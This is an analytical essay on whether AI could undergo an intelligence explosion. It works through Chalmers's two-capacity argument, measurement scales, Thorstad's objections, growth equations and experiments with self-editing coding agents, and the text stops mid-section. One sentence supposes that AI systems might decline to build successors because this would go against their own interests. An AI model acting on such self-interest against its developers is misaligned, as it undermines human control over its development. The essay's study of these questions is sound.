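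Benthall himself wanted the shorter list in order to show that an explosion is unlikely. He starts from Bostrom's equation, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement:

dI/dt = O/R

Suppose effort equals the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays at 10. A system with an intelligence of 100 then gains 10 points a year, and one with 200 gains 20, which is exponential growth. But if recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, the second system's recalcitrance is 20 and both systems gain 10 points a year, so there is no intelligence explosion.

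Benthall then argues that one essential ability, prediction, is very hard to improve. A system that predicts by updating its beliefs on evidence can make those updates more accurate only until they are exact, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently choose better starting assumptions without evidence. Its remaining option is to gather more data, which requires interacting with the outside world. A system that only rewrites its own code will therefore run out of ways to predict better.

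But a limit matters only if systems are close to it. Perfect updating is far beyond any real computer on most problems, so algorithms could improve enormously before reaching it. Yudkowsky calls it a mistake to reason "bounded, therefore harmless" and observes that a supernova isn't infinitely hot either. The system also doesn't have to find its own hardware and data, because AI companies spend heavily on both. Benthall's stronger argument is that these resources could become harder to get as systems improve, which would slow an intelligence explosion even if the machines were excellent designers.

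## Chalmers's argument with two capacities in place of intelligence

If developers can aim at design capacity directly, the argument for an intelligence explosion may work without the notion of intelligence. Chalmers gives such a version in "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", the third section of his 2010 paper. He replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. An increase in G lets a system build systems with still more G. H is a capacity we care about, such as the ability to do science. If G keeps growing from one generation to the next and H grows with it, then H explodes too.

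In his earlier version, intelligence was both G and H, so the step from G to H was easy to overlook. With two capacities, a defender of the argument has to show that a suitable G exists and that H increases with it.

### Tracking, strict and loose

Chalmers defines a parameter as a function that assigns a positive real number to every cognitive system. A parameter measures a capacity if it assigns one system a higher number than another exactly when the first has more of that capacity. Below, G and H are parameters.

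This still ranks all systems on one line, though only for one capacity at a time. Even that may not work for a broad capacity. One system might win programming contests while another is better at maintaining a large program. A parameter for "programming ability" has to rank the two, which again requires choosing weights, this time for the skills within one capacity.

G′(x), or "G prime", is the highest value of G that a system x can produce in a system it creates. If human programmers have a G of 10 and the best programming system they could build would have a G of 11, then G′ for humans is 11. The definition does not limit the time or budget for building the system.

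Tracking is a relation between two parameters within some class of systems, which Chalmers calls φ-systems. G strictly tracks H if, for any two φ-systems a and b with G(a) > G(b),

H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b)

Under strict tracking, a system with 20% more G than another has at least 20% more H. More generally, the ratio of H to G never falls as G rises. Strict tracking is false if even one pair of systems breaks this rule.

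G loosely tracks H if for every level y there is a level x such that every φ-system with G above x has H above y. Chalmers adds that this must hold "nonvacuously", meaning that there are systems with G above x. Without this condition, if no system could have G above 50, any claim about every system above 50 would count as true, and G would loosely track every capacity.

He also says informally that loose tracking means a large enough increase in G always brings some small increase in H. But these small increases must not keep shrinking, or H could go on rising without ever passing a certain level.

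### The premises and the proof

A system is downstream from us if a chain of systems leads from us to it, each created by the one before and each with more G. G is self-amplifying relative to us if it meets two conditions: G′ for us is higher than our own G, and G strictly tracks G′ in systems downstream from us. The argument is then short:

1. G is self-amplifying relative to us.
2. G loosely tracks H downstream from us.
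3. So, absent defeaters, there will be G++ and H++, systems whose G and H far exceed human levels.

To prove it, Chalmers lets AI₀ stand for us. By the first condition, we can create a system AI₁ with more G than we have. He calls the ratio of AI₁'s G to ours δ. If we have a G of 10 and AI₁ has 11, δ is 1.1.

Our G′ is at least 11, because we can create AI₁. AI₁ has 10% more G than we do, so by strict tracking its G′ is at least 10% higher than ours, which makes it at least 12.1. AI₁ can therefore create an AI₂ with that much G. The same reasoning gives an AI₃ with at least 13.31, and so on. After n generations G is at least 10 × 1.1ⁿ, which passes any level if n is large enough. The claim about H follows because, for any level of H, loose tracking guarantees that some level of G is high enough to bring it, and the sequence reaches that level of G.

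At 10% per generation, a hundredfold rise in G takes 49 generations and a thousandfold rise takes 73. These numbers depend heavily on how much better than ourselves we can make the first system. If we could make it only 1% better, the proof would guarantee a hundredfold rise only after 463 generations. If we could make it twice as good, the rise would take seven.

The proof gives a number of generations, not a number of years. Forty-nine generations take 49 years if each needs a year of work, and about four years if each needs a month. Ord calls this generation time a neglected parameter, and shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. To conclude that superintelligence will come soon after AI+, Chalmers needs the separate premise that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than our brains.

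The speed is even less certain if H tracks G only loosely. The table below compares four ways H might depend on G. In all of them, humans have a G of 10 and an H of 1, and G grows by 10% per generation.

| How H depends on G | Strict tracking | Loose tracking | Generations until H is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = G/10 | Yes | Yes | 49 |
| H = √(G/10) | No | Yes | 97 |
| H = log₁₀ G | No | Yes | 2,392 |
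| H = 2G/(G + 10) | No | No | Never, since H stays below 2 |

In the third row, H rises by 1 each time G grows tenfold, which takes about 24 generations. Both premises hold, so the conclusion does too, but few people would call this an explosion in H.

### Why tracking isn't correlation

Chalmers often speaks of "correlation" between G and H, but his definitions require something else. A rank correlation compares the order of systems on two measures and ignores the distances between them. It is a perfect 1 in every row of the table, because a system with more G always has more H. So H can grow a hundredfold in 49 generations, or never double, while the rank correlation stays perfect.

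Loose tracking can also hold where the correlation is close to zero. Suppose H equals G plus a random amount between −50 and 50. Every system with a G above y + 50 then has an H above y, whatever y is, so G loosely tracks H. If the random amount is independent of G, and both spread evenly over their ranges, the correlation is

w / √(w² + 100²)

where w is the width of the range of G in the sample. Among systems with a G between 1,000 and 1,010, the correlation is about 0.10. Among systems with a G between 1,000 and 2,000, it is 0.995. A researcher who had tested only the first group would conclude that G and H had almost nothing to do with each other.

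H does not strictly track G in this example, because a system with slightly more G often has less H. This would be a problem if H were G′, since the first premise requires strict tracking, but H only has to follow G loosely.

A strong general factor in AI models makes it more plausible that H will rise with G for a while, but it can't show whether H has a ceiling. The factor describes differences among existing models, and the second premise is about far more capable systems.

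### Does programming amplify itself?

Chalmers suggests programming ability as a candidate for G. He thinks it "not unreasonable" that we can create better programmers than ourselves, and that these could create still better ones.

The first half of this has now been partly demonstrated. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system that attempted the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, it scored 535.4 points out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. So people can build systems that beat strong human contestants at one kind of programming. But building a system that solves contest problems is a different skill from solving them, and here the people who trained the model did the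 building.

A contest score could not serve as G anyway, because nobody can score a hundred times the human record when the maximum is 600 points. Benchmark percentages also have a maximum. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the scores of agents that edit their own code, among them the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose score rose from 20% to 50% on a set of software repair tasks. A score that starts at 20% can grow by a tenth only 16 times before the next increase would take it past 100%, and a hundredfold rise takes 49 such increases. G would need to be a measure with no maximum, such as the size of the largest program that a system can write reliably.

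The other condition is that better programmers can build proportionately better programmers. *Darwin Godel Machine* nearly assumes this, because it treats a higher coding score as demonstrating a greater capacity for self-improvement.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. Self-editing agents form a family tree, in which each agent is a modified copy of its parent. The researchers correlated the score that the search method used to judge each agent with the best score among that agent's descendants. For two existing methods, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44. When the researchers instead judged each agent by the pooled success rate of its descendants, leaving out the branch that contained the best one, the correlations were between 0.51 and 0.87.

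These results don't refute the first premise. The agents covered a narrow range, starting at 40% on one benchmark and reaching at most 57%, and correlations over a narrow range can be low even when two quantities rise together in the long run. The best descendant found by a limited search is also only a rough guide to the best system an agent could have created. But strict tracking allows no exceptions, and a weak correlation is little reason to believe in it. The experiment supports a mild tendency for better programmers to have better descendants.

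An experiment by Zhang and colleagues bears on whether gains in the ability to build accumulate. Some of their agents had already learned to improve programs in other fields, and others had not. Both groups then spent 200 rounds rewriting themselves to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The experienced agents ended with an accuracy of 0.64 and the novices with 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The novices may have caught up in the ability to build, or both groups may have neared the limit of what the underlying language model could do. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

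The "superteacher" parody shows how a capacity can look self-amplifying and still fail the argument's conditions. Here G is teaching ability, and G′ is the highest teaching ability a teacher can produce in a pupil. Both conditions are doubtful. Chalmers thinks it far from clear that we can train a superteacher by extending the methods used for ordinary teachers. He also raises the possibility that the brain's limits will lead to diminishing returns in extraordinary cases. Suppose that no human brain can support a teaching ability above 20, and that today's best teachers are at 10 and can train pupils who reach 11, a gain of 10%. A teacher at 19 could produce a gain of at most about 5%, so the ratio of G′ to G would fall and strict tracking would be false. Teaching would improve for several generations and then stop at twice its present level.

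AI design plausibly differs from teaching. A teacher changes what pupils know but has to work with the brains they already have, while an AI designer can replace the learning algorithm, the model and even the hardware. The self-editing agents in these experiments are more like teachers, since the language model inside them never changes. A plateau or a run of steady gains in such an experiment would therefore be weak evidence about a system that can train new models.

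### Does anything we care about follow?

People who hope for an intelligence explosion, or fear one, usually have particular results in mind. Chalmers mentions the capacities to do science and philosophy, to create weapons, to take over the world, to bring about world peace and to be happy. Most of these don't amplify themselves. Being happy, for example, doesn't obviously make anyone better at creating happy beings. Such capacities will explode only if they increase along with another capacity that does amplify itself.

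He finds this more plausible for science than for happiness. Much scientific work consists of calculation, simulation and data analysis, all of which a good enough programmer can automate. Yet a system that could write any program might still have to wait for a clinical trial to finish. If H is the number of medical discoveries per year, it could level off like the fourth row of the table while programming ability kept rising. If H is instead the ability to draw conclusions from given evidence, slow trials don't limit it, but they would still limit how many cures an explosion in H could bring.

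If H is happiness, it is hard to see why it should track G even loosely. A system could write excellent programs and feel nothing. Loose tracking is also a claim about every system in the class, so a single series of systems with ever higher G and no happiness would make the premise false, however happy the others were.

Chalmers points out that the original argument has the same difficulty. An explosion of intelligence would interest us mainly because we expect intelligence to bring other capacities with it, and how far it does so may depend on how we measure intelligence. He suggests that intelligence might correlate well with calculation and less well with wisdom.

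### Weaker premises

As stated, the premises cover every system downstream from us, which makes them easy to refute. Chalmers gives several ways to weaken them.

Both kinds of tracking need to hold only within one class of systems, such as those with a certain architecture. This answers most of the counterexamples from the last section. It doesn't matter that geniuses can't build minds or that AlphaGo Zero can't design learning algorithms, as long as some other type of system can.

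With this restriction, the argument requires that systems in the class can create better systems of the same class, because a machine that could only build better machines of some other type would not continue the sequence. If humans don't belong to the class, as they presumably don't, the weakened argument also needs the premise that the first machine in it can build something better than itself. Strict tracking does not guarantee this. If every machine in the class could build only machines half as good as itself, the ratio of G′ to G would be 0.5 throughout, so strict tracking would hold, but the sequence would end with the first machine.

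We also cannot define the class as "systems that can create a better system of this class". The first premise would then be true by definition of every member, and the dispute would be about whether the class had any members. To be informative, the argument needs a class that we can recognise by some other feature, such as how its members work.

Another way to weaken the argument is to let G track H′ instead of H, where H′ is the capacity to create systems with H. For example, design ability could well help a designer create happy systems even if it doesn't make the designer happy. Happiness might then explode in offshoots while the main line of designers became no happier.

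Zhang and colleagues provide a small example of a system with H′ but not H. The agents that had greatly improved a mathematics grader scored 0 when they graded solutions themselves, while the graders they produced scored 0.63. When the researchers moved only one part of each agent to the new task, the part that modifies programs produced a gain of 0.62, and the part that carries out tasks produced a gain of 0.10. So the ability to create graders lay almost entirely in the part that modifies programs, which does no grading.

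These agents could compare their graders' marks with those of human experts. We have no comparable test for happiness or wisdom, and a designer who can't tell whether a system is happy will find it hard to make happier ones. The weakening also makes H depend on what the designers want. Chalmers says happiness would explode only if they chose to use their capacity to create happy systems.

G and H can also be self-amplifying jointly, if high values of both lead to significantly higher values of each. For example, programming skill alone may not be enough to build a better programmer, but programming skill and good scientific judgement together may be enough to build a system that is better at both. This allows for an explosion even if no single capacity is self-amplifying. But if judgement stopped improving, programming skill might stop improving too.

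Finally, the process need not continue indefinitely. If a hundredfold rise in G is enough, the premises have to hold for only 49 generations at 10% per generation. If H needs to rise a hundredfold and this takes a thousandfold rise in G, they have to hold for 73. Physical limits on computation are therefore an objection only if they take effect within that range. A ceiling on H at twice the human level, as in the table, would prevent an explosion, but one at a thousand times the human level would not. The argument still assumes that a hundredfold rise in G is large, and whether it is depends on the units.

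### Three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers sums up the argument as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity" and sorts the ways it could fail under these three headings.

Structural obstacles would leave us without an interesting capacity that amplifies itself. We might already be near the limit of what is possible. Higher levels might be possible, but we might not be capable enough to reach them. Or we might be able to build systems better than ourselves, but the gains might diminish after that. The first two would mean that our G′ is no higher than our G, and the third that G doesn't strictly track G′.

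He doubts the first because it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the limit. He answers the second by arguing that we can probably emulate physical systems such as brains and then improve on them. He also considers the worry that designers who improve a system by small steps will get stuck at a point where every small change makes it worse, but replies that they can notice a promising design that is quite different and switch directly to it.

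Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle. His main evidence against them is the large effect of the difference in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average person, which he calls relatively small. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that high returns will last through many generations. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design what he did.

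Thorstad grants that the argument may work without the notion of general intelligence, but argues that the example still fails. If G is design capacity, the computers that came from Turing's work would have to be good designers, and it isn't obvious that they could design anything. It also isn't obvious that Turing's lead over the average person was small, since his achievements suggest that it was enormous. These are strong objections to the example, but they leave open whether programming ability, which today's systems have, amplifies itself.

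Correlation obstacles would make the second premise false. For example, programming ability might explode without any gain in the ability to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace. Chalmers calls the strength of these connections "a substantive open question". He relies partly on H′, because he expects design ability to go together with the capacity to create scientists or peacemakers, even where the designer is neither. He suspects that enough other capacities will grow in any explosion to make it interesting.

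Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, stop systems from using capacities they have. Some are situational, such as disasters and shortages. Chalmers remarks that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or some other resource. Others are motivational. People might decide against building AI+ or prevent others from building it. AI+ systems might not want successors, because we designed them that way or because they saw that successors would be against their interests. Cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, told Chalmers that the government would not try to prevent AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

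It isn't always clear whether an obstacle is a missing capacity or a circumstance that stops a system from using a capacity it has. If a system knows how to build its successor but can't get the chips, we could describe it either way. Chalmers admits that the line is blurry and says that this hardly matters for his purposes. It matters for forecasting, though, because if a shortage of chips counts as a defeater, the statement that G will explode absent defeaters can be true even if G never explodes.

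Chalmers doesn't think anyone can decisively rule out any of the three kinds of obstacle. He thinks several interesting capacities would probably explode if nothing intervened, and that the most likely obstacle is motivation, though he finds it far from obvious that anything will intervene.

Two years later, Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his paper. He expressed "mild disappointment" that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis or on the structure of intelligence space, meaning the range of possible minds and the routes by which designers could get from one to another. He thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on these. Hutter had addressed part of the subject by considering what intelligence is and whether it has an upper bound. But we couldn't work out from an upper bound how much better a system each designer below it could build. For the version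 with two capacities, we would need to know this for G, and also what happens to H along the way.

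## How the choice of measure decides what counts as an explosion

According to Chalmers's proportionality thesis, design capacity rises in proportion to intelligence. But whether an increase counts as proportionate depends on the scale. A temperature rise from 20°C to 22°C is an increase of 10% in Celsius, about 5% in Fahrenheit and less than 1% in kelvins.

The same problem affects G, the self-amplifying capacity in Chalmers's two-capacity version of the argument. In the earlier example, humans have a G of 10 and each system builds another whose G is 10% higher. We can also describe these machines by the logarithm of G.

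| System | G | Gain in G | log₁₀ G | Gain in log₁₀ G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10 | | 1.000 | |
| AI₁ | 11 | 10% | 1.041 | 4.1% |
| AI₂ | 12.1 | 10% | 1.083 | 4.0% |
| AI₃ | 13.31 | 10% | 1.124 | 3.8% |
| AI₄₉ | 1,067 | 10% | 3.028 | 1.4% |

Strict tracking requires that the percentage gain never falls from one generation to the next. For the same series of machines, G meets this condition and log G doesn't. AI₄₉ is a hundred times as capable as humans when measured by G and three times as capable when measured by log G.

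A series that fails can also pass after a change of scale. If G rises from 10 to 11, 12 and 13, the percentage gains shrink, but 2 to the power G doubles every time. For any series in which each machine is better than the last, someone could define a measure that gives the nth machine a score of 1.1ⁿ. Without some restriction on the choice of measure, the thesis is nearly empty. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that Walsh raised a similar objection in 2016, arguing that growth that looks exponential on one measure may look linear on another.

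Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore accepts only measures that agree with our intuitive judgements well enough that his conclusion, that there will be AI far more intelligent than people, means what it seems to mean.

We may be able to recognise such an AI by intuition, at least if it beats the best human by a wide margin at every task on a long list. But we can't judge by intuition whether a step on the way there is a gain of 10% or 4%.

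Choosing a measure is harder if intelligence has many dimensions, because each capacity needs its own scale before we can weight them. Suppose a system scores 10 on both programming and planning, and its successor scores 20 and 11. With equal weights, the average rises by 55%. If we take the logarithms of the scores first, their average rises by 17%, and neither figure is intuitively better than the other.

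A defender could choose whatever scale makes the steps proportionate and use intuition only to judge the last machine. But they would then have to show that a hundredfold rise on that scale leads to a machine we would call superintelligent.

### Gains that shrink

The thesis could also fail because of diminishing returns. Chalmers describes a case like McDermott's series of shrinking steps, but in percentages. A 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … approaches 1.214, so intelligence levels off about 21% above the start, with most of the increase coming in the first three generations.

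Taking logarithms doesn't remove this ceiling, but the choice of scale affects how high it seems. In chess, Elo ratings predict results between players, and the top human ratings are about 2,800. A player rated 21% higher, at about 3,400, should score about 97% against the best humans.

Chalmers expects increasing returns, if anything. He thinks a 10% gain is likely to bring breakthroughs that make the next gain significantly larger. He adds that even a limited rise in intelligence would have some of the effects of an explosion if the machines also became much faster.

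### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad thinks the gains from self-improvement will shrink. In a paper published online in 2024 and in the 2025 volume of Philosophical Studies, he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that AI may approach the human level. But he disputes that its intelligence would then grow explosively until it exceeded ours by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

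Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow to count as an explosion. At 2% a year, a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years. Fast growth also tends to slow down. In 1960, when the world's population was growing ever faster, one model predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026, but its growth has since slowed.

Thorstad argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion dollars of research produced over forty new drugs approved by US regulators in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. A single slow step can also hold up a whole process. If engineers can't speed up a part that takes a tenth of an algorithm's running time, the algorithm will never run more than ten times as fast. Chips are also approaching physical limits, with transistors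 only about ten atoms wide.

His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

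This reason is weaker than the others because it depends on the measure. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, a more basic quantity. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, and every 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year is therefore improving linearly in rating and exponentially in strength. Its strength might still grow at a lower exponential rate than its computing power, but its progress looks linear partly because the rating scale is logarithmic.

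Thorstad also criticises Bostrom's equation, which divides effort by recalcitrance. Bostrom gets growth that reaches infinity after 18 months by assuming that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. He derives this assumption from a supposed history in which AI capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that twice the hardware doesn't mean twice the intelligence, and that the effort was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep doubling chip capacity rose eighteenfold. The point about effort is stronger because it doesn't require a unit of intelligence.

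Readers have also questioned how long growth must last to count as an explosion. In the comments on *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, one reader argues that a few days of explosive growth would be enough. The reply is that growth that soon stops would resemble the rise in population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The important question is how far AI gets before growth slows, and a fast enough process could get a long way in a few days.

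### The growth equation

Many models of self-improving AI use the equation

dA/dt = kAʳ

where A is some measure of capability, k sets the speed, and r determines how the rate of growth changes as A rises. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate at which A grows, and the result is exponential growth. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote.

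The table starts A at 1 and sets k to 1, with time in years.

| r | Growth | After 0.5 years | After 0.9 years | After 0.99 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 | 11 |
| ½ | Quadratic | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 36 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 22,026 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 2 | 10 | 100 | Infinite after 1 year |

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite in this way. The model would stop fitting before then, but it could still describe a large part of the rise.

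Diminishing returns don't always keep r below 1. Economists often model research with the equation

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, while β is positive and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If L is fixed, the exponent on A is below 1. But suppose A is the computational efficiency of AI systems that do the research. Doubling A then doubles the number of researchers that the same computers can run, and r becomes 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β.

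For example, let λ be 0.7 and β be 0.5. After A doubles, maintaining the same percentage growth takes 64% more research, because ideas have become harder to find. But the doubling has provided 100% more researchers, so growth accelerates. A commenter on *Summary* likewise argues against Thorstad that research output can grow faster than the difficulty of further progress. Thorstad claims only that defenders of the explosion hypothesis need strong arguments to overcome his objections, not that his objections make an explosion impossible.

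Two replies offer evidence. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. Tom Davidson of Forethought and a colleague also defend strong growth assumptions in a paper they announced in the forum post *rebooting the singularity*. They add that a weaker version of the singularity hypothesis is much better supported and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

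One reader of that post doubts that doubling the computing power doubles the number of useful researchers, because identical copies would share blind spots. The reply is that copies of a talented researcher could retrain and come up with different ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept weaker candidates. If the copies think too much alike, λ will be lower, and so will r.

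*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) avoids part of the problem of units. The level of AI technology "has no natural units", so data can't determine β by itself. If we measured technology by A² instead of A, β would halve. Tadepalli therefore estimates returns, the number of times a quantity doubles when total research effort doubles. In the example above, the returns are λ/β, or 1.4, and they stay the same if we use A².

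Tadepalli's model separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of computing, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. An explosion requires returns above 1 for both. The best estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, but both are very uncertain, and an explosion occurred in 49% of simulations.

### Faster than exponential without an asymptote

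Under the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date, but Ord shows that this isn't true in general. In Ord's counterexample, A is the number of AI researchers, and each one contributes in proportion to log A because they benefit slightly from each other's work. A then grows at a rate proportional to A × log A.

Here each doubling takes less time than the one before, so growth is faster than exponential. But the times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which add up without limit, so A never reaches infinity in a finite time. When r is 2, the doublings take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, so A reaches infinity after 1 unit of time.

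Ord considers this intermediate kind of growth much more likely once a model accounts for the time each generation of AI takes. If every generation takes at least a day, only finitely many fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so A can't reach infinity by then.

He proves that an asymptote requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up without limit. Generations that last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on have a finite total, so even gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would produce an asymptote. If the generations instead last 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a year and so on, their total is infinite, and there is no asymptote even if A multiplies a millionfold in each one.

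Ord thinks generation times will probably reach a minimum. In that case, growth might speed up as AI takes over research, settle into a fast exponential, and finally level off. Measurements over a limited period can't show whether a vertical asymptote lies ahead, because that depends on the whole curve. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30%, many models would imply an asymptote, but the same pattern could continue forever without one.

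### Measures that reach infinity

If a measure A grows exponentially, log A grows linearly. If log A grows exponentially, A grows faster than exponentially. But if A reaches infinity at some date, log A reaches infinity on the same date. So the choice of measure often determines whether growth is super-exponential, but it has much less effect on whether growth is heading for infinity at a finite date.

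*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) proposes the term "strong singularity" for machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. This seems to define an explosion in a way that doesn't depend on the scale. Nobody would have to agree on a threshold, since an infinite quantity passes all of them.

The proposal works only for measures that Ord calls "similar", meaning that if either grows without limit, so does the other, and many measures are not similar. For example, engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures, but it can also be measured by accuracy. Suppose an AI system that does one task an hour fails at one task in ten, then one in a hundred, then one in a thousand. Its mean time between failures rises from 10 hours to 100 and then 1,000, while its accuracy rises from 90% to 99% and then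 99.9%. If the failures stop, the mean time between failures becomes infinite, but accuracy only reaches 100%.

Ord applies this to the time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress from the evaluation nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Horizons have grown exponentially or perhaps faster, so they look like the exponentially growing performance metric that Thorstad asked for. But an infinite horizon would mean only that a system could do the benchmark's kinds of task, of any length, with perfect reliability. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

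If intelligence has many dimensions, measures can also give different results because they cover different abilities. A measure of progress in one field could go to infinity while a broader measure stayed finite. Ord suggests that even unlimited computing power might not make current systems good at tasks where no program can check the answers, since much recent progress has come from training on checkable answers. If so, an explosion in computational efficiency would not produce machines better than us at everything.

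An explosion can be dangerous without an asymptote, or even without faster-than-exponential growth. Ord observes that if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace, along with many of the same dangers. This comparison needs no unit of intelligence because it concerns only how soon machines arrive, but it assumes that faster research would produce the same machines as slower research. If AI made progress in programming ten times as fast and progress in scientific judgement only twice as fast, the resulting machines would have ability profiles that slower research might never have produced.

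## When improving one capacity improves another

Whether scientific judgement keeps up with programming depends partly on whether the changes that improve one also improve the other. Correlations between existing systems suggest that a system that programs unusually well probably reasons well too, but they don't show whether changing a system to improve its programming would also improve its reasoning. Chalmers's argument requires that when designers push G, the self-amplifying capacity, far above its present level, H, the capacity we care about, rises as a result.

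### Three ways to get the same correlation

Suppose G and H correlate at 0.8 across today's systems, and we measure both in standard deviations from the average. At least three causal structures would produce that correlation.

Both capacities may draw on a shared part of the system, such as its working memory. If we call the quality of this part A, then

G = √0.8 × A + √0.2 × e

H = √0.8 × A + √0.2 × f

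where e and f are skills specific to each capacity, and A, e and f are independent with a variance of 1. The correlation is √0.8 × √0.8, or 0.8. A designer who improves only e leaves H where it was. One who improves A enough to raise G by 5 raises H by 5 as well.

Or G may contribute to H. For example, a system that programs well can write its own simulations, and so do better science. In that case H = 0.8 × G + 0.6 × f, and raising G by 5 raises H by 4. The correlation would be the same if H contributed to G instead, but then a designer could improve G by means other than improving H, and H would not change.

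The third possibility is an outside variable, such as a company's budget. A rich company buys good training data for programming and, separately, for science, so its models do better at both than a poorer company's. The equations are the same as for the shared part, with the budget in place of A. But a designer who works on programming alone doesn't change the budget for science, unless the money for programming comes out of it.

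| Structure | How the designer raises G by 5 | Change in H |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part | Improves the shared part | +5 |
| Shared part | Improves only the skills specific to G | 0 |
| G feeds H | Any method | +4 |
| H feeds G | Any method that leaves H alone | 0 |
| Outside variable | Spends new money on G | 0 |
| Outside variable | Moves money from H to G | Below 0 |

If we found a system with a G of 5 instead of designing one, we would expect it to have an H of 4 in every row. With a shared part, for example, 4 of its 5 points would typically come from A and 1 from e. The designer's system differs because the designer chose where the 5 points came from. For the same reason, the rival explanations of g predict different effects from improving one ability, even though they fit the same correlations.

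### Five standard deviations up

A prediction of 4 for H is only an estimate, even for a system we find. The other influences on H have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6. If everything follows a bell curve, about 95% of systems with a G of 5 have an H between 2.8 and 5.2, and about 5% have an H above 5. So H will probably be very high, though not as high as G.

This assumes that the relation stays linear beyond the systems anyone has tested. On a bell curve, only about one system in 3.5 million is 5 or more standard deviations above average, and the studies of AI models' benchmark scores covered a few thousand models at most. H might level off at 3, and a sample of ordinary systems would give little sign of it.

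Even within the tested range, the best system on one measure is often not the best on the other. Among 1,000 systems, the highest G is typically about 3.2. That system's expected H is 0.8 × 3.2, or about 2.6, and about five of the 1,000 would usually have a higher H.

The forum post *Why the tails come apart* notes that tall people are better at basketball, but the tallest players aren't the best, and that the fastest servers in tennis don't win the most titles. It argues that this can happen even without a hidden drawback, such as clumsiness in very tall people. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are unrelated. If ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 are 3 above. With only ten people in the first group, none is likely to be very conscientious. But about 11 of the 500 should be at least 2 standard deviations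 above average in conscientiousness. Their two scores add up to 5 or more, compared with the 4 we expect for the most intelligent. A reader of the post ran simulations and found that the same person ranks first on both measures more than half the time only if the correlation is above about 0.95.

In this model, G still matters at the top, where each extra point of G brings 0.8 points of H on average. But the correlation between G and H is weaker there, as it is in any narrow range of G, and drops from 0.8 to about 0.38 among the top 1% on G. Anyone who compares only the leading AI models will therefore tend to underestimate how closely their abilities are related.

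For an intelligence explosion, the growing gap between G and H matters more than the fact that the system with the highest G may not have the highest H. A system with a G of 5 is expected to have an H 1 point lower, and one with a G of 10 is expected to have an H 2 points lower. If designers kept selecting machines for their programming, the machines would become superb programmers, but their other abilities would lag further and further behind, even if those abilities all kept improving.

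### Breeding for one trait

Animal breeders have a well-developed theory of this problem. A farmer who breeds only from the hens that lay the most eggs may also change the hens' weight, because some genes affect both. The biologist Russell Lande published the standard equation for several traits in 1979:

change in the averages = V × β

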